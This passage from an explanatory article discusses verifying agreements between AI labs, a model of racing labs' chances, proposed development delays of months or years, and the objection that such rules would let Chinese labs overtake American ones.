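Verification is a harder problem. A lab can gain from a secret advance even when everyone else keeps their promises. In Gan's main example, getting a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 55 per cent. Satellites could count missile launchers, but they can't show how a data centre divides its compute between customers and research. Evaluators with the same access as employees might be able to tell, so that part of Amodei's plan matters for enforcement as well as safety testing. Between countries, this access would require each side to let its rival's inspectors into its most valuable laboratories.

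The most influential objection in Washington is that the common rule would benefit China. Gan's models of racing labs leave out foreign competitors. The rule would add 51 months to development, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so Chinese labs that ignored it would have years to overtake American labs.

Amodei's wait of two or three months fits much more easily within the seven-month American lead. But if American labs had to wait before each new generation of models and Chinese labs did not, two or three waits could erase that lead. Chinese labs might slow down too, because they learn partly from American models, but nobody knows by how much. A delay of several years would require China to accept the same limits, and neither government has proposed any in the agreements announced so far.
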